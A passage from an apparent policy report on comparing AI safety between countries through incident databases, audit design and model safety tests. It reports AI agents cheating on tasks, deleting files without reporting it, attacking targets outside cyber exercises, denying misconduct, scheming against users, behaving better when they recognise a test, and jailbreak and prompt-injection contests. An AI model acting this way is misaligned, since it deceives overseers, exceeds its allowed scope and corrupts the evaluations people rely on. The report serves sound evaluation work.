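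An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat measured how much that arrangement can distort the results. Since 1996, Gujarat had required heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measured their pollution three times a year and reported to the state regulator. Auditors could lose their licences for false reports. But plants could buy an audit for less than the measurements cost, which suggests that some auditors were not taking them.

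Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They assigned half the plants at random to a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee that covered the cost of proper measurements and left a modest profit.
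- Independent technicians made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the technicians'.

The other plants kept the old system. Late in the second year, the same technicians repeated measurements at a random sample of plants in both groups, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution. Under the old system, 29% of audits reported a reading within the legal limit when the true reading was above it. Many of these false readings were just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. A regulator that calculated compliance from the reports would have overstated it by up to 29 percentage points.

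The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80%, to about 6% of audits. Auditors who worked in both groups reported more truthfully at the plants under the new system, so the change did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely plants differ, and the dirtiest plants cut the most. Those plants had the most to fear from an accurate report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme readings.

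The experiment tested the four parts together, so it cannot show how much random assignment would have achieved without the central fund and the repeat visits. Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped in the second year. They caution that the results may not carry over to other industries or countries.

In Gujarat, a plant that exceeded the legal limit risked a fine or closure. New York's Local Law 144 sets no limit, but a published impact ratio below 0.8 could help someone sue the employer for discrimination. An employer can avoid that risk by not publishing a bad result. Of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8, although auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fail that test. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool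 and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues could not tell whether any published figures were wrong. One check would be to look for an unusual cluster of ratios just above 0.8, like the cluster of readings just under the limit in Gujarat. Gerchick and colleagues have released the data needed for this check.

A city or country could apply the Gujarat audit design to hiring tools by collecting a fee from each employer, assigning approved auditors at random and having a second team repeat a fifth of the audits from the raw data. Auditors would also have to send their reports straight to the regulator, so that employers could not hold back the bad ones. Few organisations can test the most advanced models, so regulators would have to rely mainly on repeat tests, which would work only if the developer gave the second team the same access as the first.

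## Counting AI incidents and harms

Companies can follow every rule while their AI systems still hurt people, so an evaluator also needs evidence of harm. The most direct evidence comes from records of AI incidents, which volunteers, international organisations and regulators now keep. The totals in these records depend on how many incidents occur and how many are noticed and recorded.

### Who keeps the records

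The two best-known public records are the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, and human editors check whether it meets a threshold for AI involvement. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that this process produces better records but adds cases slowly and favours English-language media and prominent events. The OECD monitor uses software to scan news reports in many languages, so its totals are much larger.

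Incident trackers also define incidents differently, as *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains. The AI Incident Database includes alleged harms and near harms. The OECD monitor counts an event as an incident only if AI led to harm, directly or indirectly, and as a hazard if AI could plausibly have led to harm. If hospital software recommended a fatal dose and a nurse noticed in time, the AI Incident Database would record an incident and the OECD monitor would record a hazard.

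Laws create separate records, most of them closed to the public.

| Record | What counts | Who reports | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system | Anyone; editors decide | Every incident, with links to news reports |
| OECD monitor | Harm to which AI led, with hazards listed separately | Software that scans the news | Every incident and hazard |
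| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | Providers, to national authorities | No publication duty |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, and the Code of Practice | Serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models | Providers, to the AI Office | No publication duty |
| California, SB 53 | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Developers and members of the public, to the state's emergency services office | Anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027 |
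| US federal crash-reporting order | Certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance | Manufacturers and operators, to the road safety regulator | Individual reports, partly redacted |

Article 73 has produced no incident totals because it does not apply yet. Schwab and colleagues found that AI reporting duties elsewhere mostly run through channels that governments had built for other purposes. These duties fall on whichever companies the older rules covered, such as banks or online platforms. A bank might therefore report a failed AI model as an ordinary IT fault, and a search for AI incidents would miss it.

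### How fast the totals are rising

Stanford HAI reports that the AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%. According to Voice&Data, the news site Cybernews counted 346 incidents in the same database for 2025, which would make the rise 48%.

Totals differ mainly because the database keeps changing. Some incidents surface late or wait a long time for processing (Atherton, *AI Incident Roundup*, 2025), and the editors also update past years (Our World in Data, *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*, 2026). Stanford HAI's previous edition had already put 2024 at 233 (*The Watchtower Imperative*, 2026), so the 55% rise it reports probably compares two counts, each taken a few months after the year ended. Someone who downloads the database later compares a newer count with a 2024 total that has had an extra year of late additions,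 which makes growth look slower. With only four late additions to 2024, the rise to 346 in 2025 would be 46%. A fair growth rate would use counts taken after the same delay for each year.

Counting reports would also give a different total from counting incidents. In October 2025 the database held 5,300 reports about 1,200 incidents, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026).

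The OECD monitor recorded about 2,700 AI incidents and hazards in 2024 and 4,600 in 2025, a 70% increase. It recorded more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026 alone. The World Internet Conference, which compiled these figures, warns that changes in media coverage and collection methods can affect them.

Many of these records are not separate harmful events. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined the OECD monitor, the AI Incident Database and a third public collection. They removed OECD events in which no harm had occurred and merged duplicates. This left 9,001 incidents since 2016, fewer than the roughly 11,900 records that the OECD monitor alone had collected since the start of 2024.

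A survey of business leaders by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey does not depend on press coverage. The share of organisations that reported an AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among those affected, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. This suggests that incidents increased while the share of organisations affected stayed about the same, a smaller change than either database shows. But the survey left out China, managers may not know about every failure, and it misses most scams and deepfakes that target individuals.

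Publicity can also raise incident counts. The Loss of Control Observatory, which has UK government funding, recorded more than 300 reports in July 2026 of AI systems escaping users' control, lying or ignoring instructions. That was almost double the June figure, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). Also in July, the UK's AI Security Institute and two developers published accounts of agents acting against real systems, which may have prompted users to report problems they would otherwise have kept to themselves.

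Incident counts can rise because people report more incidents, so some studies measure attention separately. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) searched public posts for cases of AI systems scheming against their users, and found 65 in the month to 12 November 2025 and 319 in the month to 12 March 2026. It compared this increase with the change in the number of posts expressing any negative reaction to AI, because a similar increase there could have meant that people were simply posting more. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* uses Google search trends for the same purpose, and also models the delay between an event and its first report.

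### Why the safer country can look more dangerous

The number of incidents on record is the number that occurred multiplied by the reporting rate, which is the share that reach the record. A hypothetical pair of countries shows the problem:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that occurred | 200 | 100 |
| Reporting rate | 15% | 50% |
| Incidents on record | 30 | 50 |

Country A has twice as many incidents, but a ranking by recorded incidents would put it first for safety.

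Reporting rates vary with language, because incident database editors who read mostly English will miss a failure that only a Vietnamese or Amharic newspaper covered. They also vary with press freedom. A government that uses AI to watch its critics may also censor newspapers, so the most harmful systems could have the fewest recorded incidents. A country with many technology journalists and active courts will have more incidents on record.

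Disclosure also varies with the kind of harm. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the filings that US-listed companies must make to warn investors about serious risks. The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of incidents in which a system failed or came under attack, but for only 2% of incidents that harmed society as a whole, such as political disinformation. Companies reported the incident itself in 33 cases, or 1.7%. This does not show that they broke the law, because the filings exist to protect investors and some harms cost the company nothing.

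Researchers also have to decide which country an incident belongs to. In November 2024, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%. Researchers could count this incident under Turkey, where the harm occurred, to study how well Turkey protects its media, or under the United States, where Google has its headquarters, to study how well the United States supervises its developers. A dataset should record the countries of the developer, the company using the system and the people harmed, so that researchers can choose which to count by.

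### Dividing by use

A country that uses more AI will probably have more incidents, even if its systems are just as safe. Evaluators can adjust for this by dividing incidents by exposure, meaning the amount of AI use. Some of the best exposure data is for driverless cars, because California requires companies to report how many miles their test vehicles drive autonomously. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* uses these mileage records to calculate incident rates.

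Exposure data for other systems are much weaker. To estimate the use of deepfake tools, the same study used GitHub stars, the bookmarks that programmers give to software projects, and reduced their value over time. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, publishes the share of companies with at least ten workers that use AI, by industry. Stanford HAI reports that nearly 53% of the population has adopted generative AI and that 88% of organisations use some kind of AI. These percentages don't measure how much each user relies on AI, so an employee who asks a chatbot one question a month and a company that runs a thousand agents could each count as one user.

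Developers have better figures. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07% of its weekly ChatGPT users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Regulators could ask developers for these figures by country.

The right measure of exposure also depends on who is at risk. Many victims of AI never use the system that harms them. For example, a stranger may use AI to turn a woman's photograph into a sexual image. Everyone whose photograph is online is exposed to this harm, so dividing by the number of users would misleadingly make a country with few users and many victims look especially dangerous.

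Adjusting for exposure, such as the number of users, does not correct for unrecorded incidents. If countries A and B each have 10 million users and record 30 and 50 incidents, their rates are 3 and 5 per million, and A looks safer even if it had more incidents than B and recorded fewer of them.

### Weighting by severity

A raw count gives a misleading advertisement the same weight as a fatal crash. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a project that classifies AI risks, uses an automated system to rate the severity of every entry in the AI Incident Database across 13 categories of harm. Around half of the reported incidents involve systems that generate video, voices or images, so the total reflects deepfakes more than medical software or hiring tools.

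The weights given to minor and severe incidents can decide how countries rank. Suppose one country has 40 minor incidents and another has 5 severe ones. If a severe incident counts as 5 minor ones, the first country has the worse total, 40 against 25. If it counts as 10, the second country has the worse total, 50 against 40. Since no scientific test can settle the right weight, evaluators should publish the number of incidents at each severity level and show whether other weights change the ranking.

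*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) found another weakness by applying a five-level severity scale to real cases. At the peak of one episode, xAI's chatbot Grok generated about 6,700 nonconsensual sexual images of people per hour. A single image might score two or three, while the whole episode would score four or five. But the episode did not reach level four in any one category, because the scale's descriptions fit distress and loss of dignity poorly. It scored three in several categories, and the method had no way to combine those scores.

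Evaluators could instead count only deaths and serious injuries, which are harder to hide and probably reported at higher and more similar rates across countries. But this would leave few events to compare, especially for the catastrophes that some laws aim to prevent.

### Estimating the incidents nobody recorded

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and releasing them, then checking how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. This method, called capture-recapture, also works with lists of incidents:

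Estimated total = incidents on list 1 × incidents on list 2 ÷ incidents on both

Suppose one list has 60 incidents, another has 40, and 12 appear on both. The first list contains 12 of the 40 incidents on the second, or 30%. If it also contains 30% of all incidents, the total is 60 ÷ 0.3, or 200. Together the lists contain 88 different incidents, so 112 would be missing from both. This estimate is rough because it relies on only 12 matches. A version of the calculation that corrects for small samples gives 191, with a 95% range of about 120 to 265.

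The method assumes that the lists are independent, so that an incident on one is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Lists that rely on the news break this assumption. Suppose 300 incidents occurred and newspapers covered 100 of them. One list picks up 60 of the 100 and the other picks up 40, each without regard to the other. They would share about 24 incidents, and the estimate would be 60 × 40 ÷ 24, or 100, which leaves out the 200 incidents newspapers didn't cover. The underestimate would be largest in countries whose newspapers cover the smallest share of AI failures, so the correction could again make those countries look safer.

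Missed matches, by contrast, raise the estimate. If coders overlook 4 of the 12 matches, it goes from 200 to 300. Allmendinger and colleagues told their automated coders to keep two records apart when in doubt, because a wrong merger would erase an incident. That rule suits a catalogue, but it would inflate a capture-recapture estimate.

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public tracker of cyberattacks in which the attackers used AI, shows how little publishers can overlap in the attacks they report. Of 289 attacks up to 17 November 2026, 57 had at least two independent publishers, 201 had only one, and 31 came only from an incident database. A formula by the statistician Anne Chao estimates the minimum number of unseen cases by squaring the number seen once and dividing by twice the number seen exactly twice. Since at most 57 attacks had exactly two publishers, the minimum is 201² ÷ (2 × 57),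 or about 350 unpublished attacks. This is probably too high, because some attacks are visible only in one AI company's logs and could never have had a second publisher.

A second list of incidents that does not come from journalists would help most. Candidates include court cases, insurance claims, hospital records and the reports that companies must file with regulators. A regulator could compare its confidential files with the public databases and publish the overlap without naming companies. These lists would still not be fully independent of news coverage, since a company may file a report only after a journalist calls.

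### When more reports are good news

In aviation, a near miss is an event such as two aircraft coming dangerously close without colliding. Gomez and colleagues note that the international rules on accident investigation also cover near misses and follow a no-blame principle. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots, air traffic controllers and others, which give investigators a chance to fix problems before they kill someone. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental breach if the pilot reports it promptly. By the late 2010s, people were filing about 100,000 reports a year, while flying had become far safer than in the 1970s.

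AI companies probably have many near misses to report. Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, relays an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had recorded tens of thousands of security incidents involving AI agents, most of them not known to have caused harm outside the companies. If developers reported them all, official totals would multiply without any change in safety. A ranking that penalised a country for the higher totals would encourage companies to look for incidents less carefully.

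But a rise in near misses can also mean that systems have become more dangerous. The number of serious harms helps to distinguish the two. In this invented example, two countries start from the same position:

| | Both countries, year 1 | Country C, year 2 | Country D, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near misses reported | 200 | 600 | 600 |
| Serious harms | 20 | 18 | 60 |
| Near misses per serious harm | 10 | 33 | 10 |

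In country C, where near misses rose relative to harms, people are probably reporting more of what happens. In country D, near misses and harms tripled together, so either its systems became less safe or people used them three times as much. Data on usage would help show which. The comparison works only if the definition of a near miss stays the same, since companies could also raise the ratio of near misses to harms by reporting trivial faults.

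If reporting improves, the delay between an event and its report should shorten, and companies should report more incidents before outsiders discover them. A regulator could also estimate the reporting rate by inspecting a random sample of company logs. Suppose it examines 1,000 of a developer's one million agent sessions and finds 5 near misses. That implies about 5,000 in all, so if the developer reported 500, its reporting rate was about 10%. With only 5 cases in the sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 31%, and a larger sample would narrow the range. The regulator would need access to the logs and one definition of a near miss for every company.

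### What a common form would need

Gomez and colleagues compared the EU's definition of a serious incident with California's definition of a critical safety incident and found that they cover different events. The table applies both definitions to four hypothetical events involving a model powerful enough to fall under both laws.

| Event | EU AI Act | California, SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot's advice leads to one user's death | Reportable | Not reportable |
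| A cyber breach causes psychological harm among 10,000 users | Reportable if the harm to health is serious | Not reportable if it falls below the law's thresholds |
| A model in normal use deceives its developer to evade controls, and nobody is hurt | Not reportable unless it breaches fundamental rights | Reportable if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe |
| A thief copies a model's weights, and no harm follows | Not reportable | Not reportable |

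California's main threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. This is easy to apply but excludes most harm. The EU covers much smaller harms but sets no number for "serious", so two honest providers could report the same event differently. Gomez and colleagues suggest a middle option based on the EU's rules for digital failures at banks and other financial firms. Those rules have several measurable thresholds, such as more than 100,000 clients affected, more than 24 hours of disruption or more than €100,000 in losses. They also require firms to add up failures that have the same root cause.

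The European Commission itself has separate reporting templates for high-risk systems and for the most powerful general-purpose models. The OECD proposed a common framework for reporting AI incidents in 2025. To support comparisons between countries, a shared form would need at least these fields:

- when the event began, when someone discovered it and when the company reported it
- the countries of the developer, the company using the system and the people harmed
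- the model and its version
- the number of people harmed, the type of harm, the financial loss and the duration
- whether harm occurred or was narrowly avoided
- who discovered the event
- the root cause, with a code that links related reports
- the number of users or tasks in each country during the same period

The form should collect events below every country's legal threshold. Each regulator could then count the events its own law covers, and researchers could apply one definition to all the events. With start dates, researchers could also place events in the right year. Allmendinger and colleagues found a start date for only 1,036 of their 1,901 incidents and had to use the database date for the rest.

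Some harms, such as emotional dependence on chatbots, build up gradually across many users and never appear as separate events. Gomez and colleagues propose monitoring the rate of dependence, as banks monitor fraud losses, and alerting the authorities when it rises abnormally. Developers would first have to agree on what to measure. OpenAI counts users with signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, while Anthropic counts conversations that could seriously weaken a person's independent judgment, so their figures cannot be added together or compared.

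## Using safety tests of AI models as an early indicator

Incident records describe harm that has already happened. For the most serious risks, such as an AI-assisted biological attack or a system that its developer can no longer control, a country may have nothing on record until the first disaster. If the risk of a catastrophe were 45% a year, there would still be about a 5% chance of five years without one (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). At the usual 95% confidence level, five years without a catastrophe therefore rule out only a yearly risk above 45%.

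Safety tests of AI models are the most developed early indicators. The World Internet Conference recommends testing models for dangerous capabilities before release when the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse, with danger thresholds set in advance.

### What safety tests measure

A capability test measures whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a computer network or help someone make a weapon. Testers usually switch off the safeguards to find out what the model could do if the safeguards failed. A safeguard test measures how hard it is to get the model to do what its developer has tried to block. A misconduct test gives the model an ordinary task and records how often it breaks the rules without being asked to.

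The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published results of all three kinds. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes tests of OpenAI's models against a simulated company network with no planted weakness. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

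AISI reported in December 2025 that its testers had bypassed the safeguards of every system they had examined. But the time they needed had risen from about ten minutes for one model to more than seven hours for another released six months later.

The misconduct results, by contrast, got worse. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that, in a simulated cyber exercise, GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside the exercise more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 had. Averaging the three kinds of result would hide that OpenAI's models had become more capable and, on this test, behaved worse.

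A skilled model with strong safeguards may be safer to release than a weaker one with none, so a high capability score is not in itself a sign of poor oversight. The higher the score, the more the other two kinds of result matter.

### Public ratings of models and companies

Gray Swan, an American AI security company, runs public contests in which people try to break models' safeguards. In a contest with AISI in the spring of 2025, participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, and about 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded (Gray Swan, 2025). The organisers kept the models anonymous, so nobody could use the results to score countries.

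Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, identifies the models it tests by name. The company writes the tests, keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train on them, and publishes every result. Its 17 benchmarks cover safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, as well as how AI agents behave. Each safeguard score is the chance that a single attempt to get past the safeguards succeeds. For chemical misuse, the score was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

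Those figures look small, but an attacker can try again. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be:

Chance of a break = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one break would be about 51% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 95% for Gemini 4 Neon. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from failure but may also repeat methods that never work. A break also doesn't mean that the attacker obtained anything useful. Still, a national measure should specify the number of attempts, because the same safeguards can look strong or weak depending on that number.

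The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns for stronger controls on AI, rates companies instead of models. For its AI Safety Index, outside experts grade each company on subjects such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The American companies xAI and Meta and the Chinese companies Z.ai and DeepSeek received a D, and Alibaba received a D−. The grades depend on companies' practices and disclosure as much as on how safe their models are, so they are closer to a measure of company policy than to a test result.

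### A national average from the Gray Swan figures

Gray Swan's cheating test, a misconduct test, runs each agent through 25 scenarios and reports the average share of runs in which the agent cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up storage space, deleted a large file that another team was still using, and did not report it. The table shows published rates for nine models from American companies.

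| Model | Company | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The American average is 18.3%, but the median is 8.0%. Six of the nine models score below 15% and two score above 50%. Counting only each company's best model gives 16.0%. If Google withdrew Gemini 3.8 Flash, the average would fall to 12.7% without any change in law or in any other model.

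Google's two models, at 8.0% and 62.8%, differ by more than the best OpenAI model and xAI's Grok do. Google built both under the same national rules, so most of the spread must come from differences between companies and between releases. For example, Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5. If a regime aims to prevent rare disasters, the highest rate among widely used models is more relevant than the average, because one bad model can cause a disaster.

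Small differences in score are weak evidence that one model is safer than another. Faisal reports a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. A score of 0.8% could mean that the agent cheated in one of five runs of a single scenario and never in the other 24 scenarios. The ranking of models also depends on the test. Google's newest models were among the strongest in tests of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads.

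Gray Swan funds its public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to developers. One of its founders, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and OpenAI's models had the best results on cheating. This does not show that the tests were biased. Outsiders can examine the published data for each model and environment but not the private questions, so a public body should repeat some of the tests before a government relies on them.

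It is also uncertain whether cheating on a routine task predicts serious harm. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the argument that it does. In support, Faisal cites an Anthropic finding that models that learned to cheat in training later showed more serious misconduct. But nobody has yet shown that countries whose people use models with lower cheating rates have fewer incidents.

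### Which country a model belongs to

As with incidents, evaluators can assign a model to its developer's country if they are studying how well that government supervises developers, or to the countries where people use it if they are studying public safety. If they used the developer's country, all the models in the table would count as American and most countries would have no score. Schwab and colleagues treat even France and Canada as borderline cases, because Mistral and Cohere build general-purpose models with less computing power than frontier models require. The developer's country can also be unclear. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and a parent company in California, so Gemini could count towards either country's score.

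If evaluators went by where people use the models, each country's score would be an average weighted by use. Take two hypothetical countries whose people use only two of the models above:

| | Share using GPT-6.2 Astra | Share using Gemini 3.8 Flash | Weighted cheating rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country E | 80% | 20% | 13.2% |
| Country F | 20% | 80% | 50.4% |

Neither country built the models, and the difference could come from prices or from which phones people buy. It could also come from policy, if country E's government bars its agencies from buying agents that cheat often. The weighted rate therefore measures what people are exposed to, and an evaluator needs other evidence to attribute the difference to a regulator.

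Safety test results should be kept in separate columns for models made in a jurisdiction and models used there. The United States would have figures in both columns, and Kenya mainly in the second. Anyone can download and alter an open-weight model, so a business may remove the safeguards that the developer tested. Evaluators should then test the altered version and record the result under the country where the business offers it.

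### When a better score does not mean a safer model

A model may behave well because it recognises a test. In the summer of 2026, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of an AISI cyber test, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Newer models did better when researchers repeated the scenario. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models did better because of better training or because they were aware of the test.

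A model's ability to recognise tests could greatly affect its score. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of runs when it does not recognise a test and in 2% when it does. If it recognises one test in ten, testers will record a rate of 18.2%. If a later version recognises nine in ten, they will record 3.8%, even though it behaves the same outside tests. Testers can reduce the problem by making scenarios more realistic and by reporting how often the model mentions that it may be in a test. Such reporting is only a partial remedy, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

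Tests also become too easy to measure progress in newer models. In June 2026, METR (2026), an American organisation that evaluates AI models, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not use them to set an upper limit on what the model could do. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, explains that by August Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research no longer distinguished between strong models. On AISI's network test, GPT-5.6 Sol had no successes and GPT-6.2 Astra had 12 out of 12. The Wilson interval for Astra's success rate is still 76% to 100%, and a stronger model could not score higher. When an institute replaces a test, it should run the old and new versions on the same models for a while so that it can compare results from before and after the change.

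Results from different setups do not belong in one table either. AISI points out that it switched off the cyber safeguards, so its results do not describe the models as the public uses them. The institute also reported that a setup error had given the models extra starting access. Definitions differ as well:

- AISI counts a model as cheating if it goes outside the scope of its task or breaks an explicit rule. It uses another AI model to detect this, and treats the results as minimum figures because the detector can miss cases.
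- NIST, the US standards agency, studied agents that solved test problems with information they should not have had. It used data from other projects, with different models and numbers of attempts for each test, and warns against reading the counts as absolute rates.
- Gray Swan also counts actions that cross a boundary in everyday office tasks, such as deleting another team's file.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models AISI tested for cheating on cyber tasks cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. A model's rate on that test cannot be compared with its rate on Gray Swan's. The risk may also grow even if the rate on one test stays steady. The Decoder reports AISI's warning that more capable models could find ways to cheat that are harder to detect and do more harm.

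The developer can also choose what the public learns. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers biological, cyber and self-improvement capabilities in detail, but OpenAI chose the tests and how to present them. Public trackers miss models that companies use only internally. In August, Anthropic disclosed one such model, Model 2, which it does not plan to release.

Even an excellent safeguard score doesn't show that the safeguards run on every conversation. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on conversations with its contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. Someone testing the public product during that time would have seen the filters working. Regulators should therefore test a company's models and also check its logs to see which conversations the safeguards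 covered.

### Grading the evidence behind a safety claim

Some developers now combine their test results into a written argument that a model is safe enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its argument about misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developer did not intend) into eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and a later one is that the company's safeguards would probably prevent the worst harm. Because the claims are separate, a reader can see which one an objection would affect. Anthropic also lists its doubts, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

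METR's reviews judge separately whether a company's conclusion is right and whether its evidence is good enough to support it. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 carried a very low risk of catastrophe from automated research. Part of the evidence was a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone, but it agreed because later tests, including its own, had shown that the model could not automate research in key fields.

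In the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reached a similar conclusion. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic said, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on the safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

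For an early indicator, the reason a model is judged safe matters more than the judgment itself. If a model is safe because it cannot do much harm, a more capable successor may not be. Two companies could both have a "low" risk rating, one because its safeguards work and the other because its models are weak, but only the first would be likely to keep that rating as its models became more capable.

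| Review | Company's claim | METR's view of the claim | METR's view of the evidence | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Very low risk from automated research | Agreed | Inadequate to establish the claim | Risk report and some non-public material |
| October 2026 | Low risk from misaligned models | Agreed, as a best guess | Far from adequate to rule out misalignment | Internal risk report only |
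| November 2026 | Low risk from automated research | Agreed, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold | Several plausible readings of much of the unpublished evidence | Extensive non-public data |

The November verdict comes from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on a larger study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, so readers know how much they have to take on trust. Because the reviewers had better access, their conclusions have a firmer basis, but the public can check less of the evidence behind them.

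The terms of a review also affect how much readers can rely on it. In October, Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it removed nothing and asked only for minor changes. According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), six METR staff have had nearly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk team since 15 October, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

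Critics doubt that this amounts to oversight. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR has close personal ties to the industry and too few staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a centre that also hosts some of them. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) also asks whether Anthropic's arrangement will create meaningful oversight.

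The objection that METR lacks authority is hard to answer, since METR cannot stop a release. The objection that it lacks independence is weaker for its evidence grades, because it has repeatedly published findings that embarrassed Anthropic, but matters more for its overall verdicts, which have so far agreed with Anthropic's. A regulator could reduce the doubt about independence by choosing the reviewer and paying it from a central fund, as the Gujarat regulator did for pollution audits.

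Comparing countries would also require reviews of more than one company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot that covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four are American, so the pilot could support comparisons between companies but not between countries. For each jurisdiction, an evaluator could record how many leading developers have published a risk report, how many of those reports outsiders have reviewed, what access the outsiders had, and how they graded the evidence.

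### Testing the same model in several countries

Governments have begun to work on common testing methods. Nine countries and the EU founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. Its members have run joint exercises in which several institutes test the same models.

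The third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore's institute led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK's led on cybersecurity. For fraud and leaks, the institutes ran tests in nine languages with two models as agents and two others as judges, and people then checked the judges' decisions. The aim was to find problems in the testing methods, so the scores are not a ranking of models or countries.

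The human check matters because an automated judge may be less accurate in some languages. Suppose an agent behaves safely in 80% of cases in both English and Swahili. If the judge is right 95% of the time in English, the measured safe rate will be 77% (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05). If it is right 75% of the time in Swahili, the measured rate will be 65%. The agent would look 12 percentage points less safe in Swahili only because the judge is less accurate in that language.

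To produce figures that countries could compare, the institutes would need to agree on at least these points:

- the exact version of each model, and the date of the test
- whether the safeguards are on
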